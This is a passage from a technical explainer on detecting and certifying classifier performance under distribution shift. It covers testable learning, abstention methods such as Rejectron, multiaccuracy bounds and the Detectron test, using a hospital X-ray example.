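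In a twelve-week simulation on the customer data, the method had a lower average error than importance weighting but missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause. Labels arrived only after 37 days, so a company relying on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than five weeks late.

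### When is an estimate enough?

I would use these estimates where mistakes do little harm and can soon be corrected with labels. They can help the second hospital decide which batch of X-rays to label first, or which two of ten networks to test properly. For comparing networks, I would choose the nuclear norm or optimal transport over ATC, based on the Camelyon17 results.

The estimates also mostly err on the optimistic side, so a high predicted error is a better reason to reject a network than a low one is to accept it. If ATC predicts an error of 25% and the hospital tolerates 10%, the network is probably unsuitable. If ATC predicts 8%, the network may still be unsuitable, since a typical underestimate of 8.4 points would put the true error above 16%.

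A hospital therefore needs an upper limit on the network's error before letting it read X-rays without a doctor's check. Labeling a few hundred randomly chosen target X-rays gives a usable limit without any assumption about the shift. If nobody can label that many, a DIS² bound is a more cautious choice than an estimate with no guarantee, provided the hospital accepts the bound's assumption about the critic.

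## Can a learner test for harmful shift and refuse to predict?

An accuracy estimator always returns a number, even for a hospital whose X-rays look nothing like the training data. A learner could instead refuse to output a classifier when the target data give it no basis for a guarantee. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes this a formal requirement and gives fast algorithms that meet it for some simple classes of classifiers.

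### Accept with a guarantee, or reject

The learner receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h. For an error level τ and a failure probability δ that the user chooses, it must satisfy two conditions:

- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then the target error of h is at most τ.
- **Completeness:** if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

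Either condition is trivial alone, since a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. The source inputs must follow a distribution of a known kind, such as a Gaussian, but the target inputs can follow any distribution. This basic version also assumes that λ is 0, which means some classifier in H makes no errors on either the source or the target distribution.

Soundness limits how often the learner accepts a bad classifier, which differs from how often an accepted classifier is bad. With δ = 0.05, a learner that faces 100 harmful shifts may accept the classifier in about five cases, and all five accepted classifiers would be bad.

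For thresholds, such a learner is easy to build. Suppose the source covers [0, 1] and the true threshold is 0.31. The labeled source X-rays nearest the threshold are a healthy one at 0.305 and a diseased one at 0.312. If the true rule is a threshold, only X-rays between these two values have uncertain labels. The learner measures what share of the target falls in that band and accepts if the share is safely below τ. It accepts a target on [1, 2], where the original bound was vacuous, and rejects one concentrated around 0.31.

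Klivans and colleagues call the band a disagreement region. The same method works for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary) when the boundary passes through the center of the source distribution. If the boundary may lie far from the center, nearly all source examples can have the same label, and locating the boundary can take exponentially many examples.

### Why not just measure the distance?

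A learner could apply the classical bound by computing the divergence and refusing to predict if it is large. This needs only a moderate amount of data for a class of moderate VC dimension, but all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives what it describes as the first proof that computing the discrepancy is hard in general. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that a polynomial-time learner therefore gets no guarantee from distance bounds without strong assumptions about the target.

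Testing directly whether source and target inputs have the same distribution is also impractical, since it can take a number of samples exponential in the number of features. Soundness and completeness require neither calculation, only a test that harmful targets almost always fail and the source distribution almost always passes. The test may reject any number of harmless shifts.

### How matching moments certifies transfer

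A moment is the average of a product of features, such as the average of x₁ or of x₁²x₃, and its degree is the number of factors. The main algorithm of Klivans and colleagues has two steps:

1. Estimate all target moments up to degree 2k, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from the source moment.
2. Otherwise, write the labels as +1 and −1, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the source labels by least squares, and output its sign.

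This works if every rule f in the class has two sandwiching polynomials, p_down and p_up, of degree at most k, such that p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up at every possible input. The average of (p_up − p_down)² on the source must also be small.

Where the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1. The target error is therefore at most the average of (p − f)². Since f lies between the two sandwiching polynomials,

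$$\varepsilon_T\le\mathbb E_T[(p-f)^2]\le 2\,\mathbb E_T[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2]+2\,\mathbb E_T[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2]$$

The two expressions on the right are averages of polynomials of degree at most 2k, so they depend only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match closely enough, both averages are nearly the same on the target as on the source, where the learner can make them small. Suppose that (p − f)² and (p_up − p_down)² both average 0.01 on the source. Then (p − p_down)² averages at most 0.04, and the limit on target error is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, apart from sampling error.

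The sandwich has to hold on every input because the target may contain inputs that the source never produces. A polynomial that is close to f on the source could be far from f on those inputs.

The running time is about d^O(k), where d now stands for the number of features. Klivans and colleagues combine moments with disagreement regions in some cases, and their results include:

| Class | Source inputs | Is λ > 0 allowed? | Running time |
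|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the center | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | Yes | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | No | d^O(log 1/τ) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 features | Yes | d^Õ(1/τ²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on ±1 features | Yes | d^O(log(s/τ)) |

(Õ hides logarithmic factors.) These are large improvements on exponential time, but they aren't practical for images. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 features, and even k = 2 requires about 46 billion moments.

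### What no such learner can do

When λ isn't 0, the soundness condition must allow a larger target error. For the moment-matching algorithm, the limit is 32λ + τ. In the brightness example, where λ is 0.08, this limit exceeds 2.5, so the certificate is itself vacuous. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the limit to λ plus the lowest source error of any classifier in H plus τ, which is at most 0.16 + τ in the same example.

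No algorithm can remove λ altogether. Suppose the two hospitals have identical X-rays but opposite labels, so that λ is 1. Because the inputs match, completeness requires the learner to accept. It receives the same data as it would if the labels matched too, so it has to output a classifier with low source error. That classifier is wrong on nearly all of the target. Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived, but a learner without target labels can't rule it out.

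For some classes, this kind of learning needs exponentially many examples in d even if λ is 0. One is the class of convex sets under a Gaussian source, where a classifier labels everything inside some convex region 1. Another is the class of monotone functions on ±1 features, where raising a feature can never change a label from 1 to 0. For both, any learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples once d is large enough, even for τ = 0.1. Learning either class without shift takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, so certifying a classifier under shift can take much longer than learning one without shift.

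### Testing the classifier that training produced

The algorithm above ignores the classifier when it compares moments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead train h first and then test its fixed-classifier discrepancy. Their test multiplies each product of features by h's prediction, +1 or −1, and compares the averages on source and target. It requires the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials to be small, rather than the average squared gap, which makes some classes exponentially faster to learn.

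They can also localize the discrepancy, provided training guarantees that the true rule is among the admitted partners. Admitting fewer partners makes the test easier but requires a stronger guarantee from training. For regions bounded by several flat surfaces, under a Gaussian source, accurate training locates the boundary of the true rule. The test then only needs to check that not too many target inputs lie near the boundary of h, which takes polynomial time. The first hospital could do the computationally heavy training and the second could run the faster test.

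This version also helps with a weakness of the completeness condition. Two hospitals never have exactly the same distribution of X-rays, so a learner could satisfy the original definition and still reject every hospital whose difference from the source it can detect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantee acceptance for a wide family of targets that are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in thin slices, even when they are far from the source and have several separate peaks.

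### Refusing one X-ray at a time

Suppose 5% of the second hospital's X-rays come from a new machine, and the source data doesn't show how to label them. A learner that has to certify a target error of 3% must reject all of the hospital's X-rays. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain on individual inputs instead, so a doctor could read those 5% and the network could read the rest.

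The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the source. It then searches H for a classifier that agrees with h on the source inputs but disagrees with h on many target inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining target inputs. DIS² trains a critic in a similar way, but it adds the disagreement to an error bound, whereas Rejectron removes the inputs where the classifiers disagree.

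If the true rule belongs to H, it nearly agrees with h on the source, so it is one of the classifiers that the search could return. Once the search finds no more candidates, the true rule can't disagree with h on many of the remaining target inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_S[\text{abstain}]+\Pr_T[\text{predict and err}]\le\tau$$

For VC dimension v and n examples from each distribution, τ shrinks roughly as √(v/n). This is slower than the v/n rate without shift, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable.

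The formula limits abstention on the source because no useful limit on the target is possible in general. When the hospitals share no X-rays, the learner may have to abstain on the whole target. The error term counts mistakes as a share of all target inputs, so if τ is 0.05 and the learner predicts on only 10% of the target, up to half of those predictions could be wrong.

A learner that can abstain on single inputs can also judge a whole target, by rejecting the target when it would abstain on too many inputs. The reverse doesn't hold in general, and abstaining on single inputs seems to be computationally harder. As Klivans and colleagues note, the known algorithms rely on solving learning problems believed to be intractable even for very simple classes. With noisy labels, if the best rule errs on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions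 below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

### A benchmark without the source-error term

The classical bound for a fixed classifier adds its source error, its discrepancy and λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the first of these terms by training for a different goal. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h')\big]$$

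If this is small, then h disagrees with each classifier in H on the target hardly more often than that classifier errs on the source. The definition uses source labels and target inputs but no target labels. Replacing ε_T(h, h′) with ε_S(h, h′) gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), a notion that comes from complexity theory and work on algorithmic fairness. Two inequalities connect the new quantity to the discrepancy and the target error:

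$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)\le\mathrm{MAE}(h)+\Delta_H(h),\qquad \varepsilon_T(h)\le\mathrm{SMAE}(h)+\lambda$$

The first inequality follows from replacing target disagreement with source disagreement plus the discrepancy. The second uses the best joint classifier h*. The target error of h is at most ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), and ε_T(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h*) + SMAE(h). The two errors of h*, ε_S(h*) and ε_T(h*), sum to λ.

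A known algorithm can make MAE(h) nearly 0 by repeatedly calling an ordinary learner for H. The resulting bound is the discrepancy plus λ, with no separate source-error term. In the earlier example without shift, where the best classifier misclassified 35% of inputs, this lowers the bound from 1.05 to 0.70.

However, the classifier with the lower bound may be the worse one. Suppose the 35% of wrong labels in that example are equally likely for every X-ray, and H contains both the best classifier and its reverse. MAE(h) is 0 only if h disagrees with the best classifier on exactly 35% of inputs. The actual error of h is then 45.5%, compared with 35% for the best classifier, even though h has the lower bound.

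The joint error λ remains in the bound because SMAE does not depend on the target labels. In the earlier example with a source on [0, 1], a target on [1, 2] and a correct source threshold of 0.31, SMAE for thresholds is 0.31. The bound on target error is therefore 0.31 if all target patients are diseased (λ = 0) and 1 if they are all healthy (λ = 0.69), which in the healthy case is exactly the target error. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE always equals the largest possible difference between target error and λ over all labelings of the target, so no smaller term could replace it in a bound of this form.

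He also redefines testable learning so that acceptance certifies SMAE(h) ≤ τ. The existing tests still work once the training step aims for low multiaccuracy error. The stronger requirement allows known hardness results to carry over. For halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages need time d^Ω(1/τ).

The number of samples the learner needs depends on the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well the class fits random labels. If this complexity is at most τ for m examples, then m examples suffice, up to factors that depend on τ and δ. If it is still well above τ, the learner needs at least on the order of √m. The square root arises because the target could consist of m fixed X-rays that came from the source distribution. A sample much smaller than √m would rarely contain the same X-ray twice, so it would look like ordinary source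 data and the learner would have to accept, even though a rich class can contain a rule that treats those m X-rays differently from all others. For networks that can memorize 50,000 images, √m is only about 224, so the result doesn't rule out a test with modest samples, but it guarantees one only at sample sizes too large for the networks to memorize.

### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) develops Rejectron's idea into a test for trained networks and decision-tree models. Its method, Detectron, trains up to five critics of the same type as the deployed model to fit the labeled source data and disagree with the deployed model on a small target sample. All the target disagreements together count for less than one source example, so fitting the source data takes priority. Each new critic tries to disagree only on the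 target inputs where all earlier critics agreed with the deployed model.

Critics that are flexible enough could memorize the target sample and disagree with the model on every input. To account for this, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times with fresh source samples of the same size. It flags a shift if the critics disagree with the model on a larger share of target inputs than the 95th percentile of those runs, which keeps the false-alarm rate near 5%. A second version compares the uncertainty of the critics' and model's averaged predictions instead.

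Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three real shifts with very small target samples. The table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which the second version detected the shift, alongside the percentage for the best of seven other methods at each sample size.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
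| | Best alternative | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best alternative | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best alternative | 15% | 51% | 98% |

The result on tissue images from new hospitals is impressive for a sample of only ten images, but Detectron missed almost two thirds of the ten-image CIFAR-10 samples.

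Marchant and colleagues retested the method on the heart-disease records with their consistent loss for training critics. They used the original five severity levels, since the two losses are equivalent when there are only two labels. Detectron's original loss has the same flaw as the DIS² loss, and with five labels it affects inputs where the source density is between a quarter and the whole of the target density (after weighting the disagreements). They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a shifted sample scores higher than an unshifted one. Over 500 repetitions, the results were:

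| Target inputs | Original loss | Consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The confidence intervals don't overlap at any sample size. This is good evidence that the loss matters when target data are scarce, but it comes from one small tabular dataset.

### An alarm is not a certificate

Detectron can't establish that a shift is harmful, although it is described as a test for "harmful" shift. A critic that identifies the second hospital's X-rays by their dark edges can trigger the test even if the model labels all of them correctly. Ginsberg and colleagues chose shifts on which accuracy had fallen, so their main results don't show how often harmless shifts trigger it. The theorem that motivates the test concludes only that the input distributions differ. It also applies to critics evaluated on fresh target inputs, but Detectron saves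 data by evaluating them on the same inputs it trained them on.

When Detectron raises no alarm, the result is even harder to interpret, because the target error could have any value, particularly if the sample has only ten X-rays. A learner that accepts in the sense of Klivans and colleagues, by contrast, certifies a target error of at most τ, or τ plus a term that depends on λ.

The theorems that certify an error level cover classes such as halfspaces and decision trees, and most of them assume Gaussian or uniform source inputs. X-ray pixels follow neither distribution. Stavropoulos also cites a 2025 paper on certifiable guarantees for neural networks under shift, but none of the algorithms described here can certify an ordinary deep network trained on medical images. The second hospital can use Detectron to decide when to stop relying on a network, but it still needs target labels or an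 untestable assumption to decide when a network is safe to deploy.
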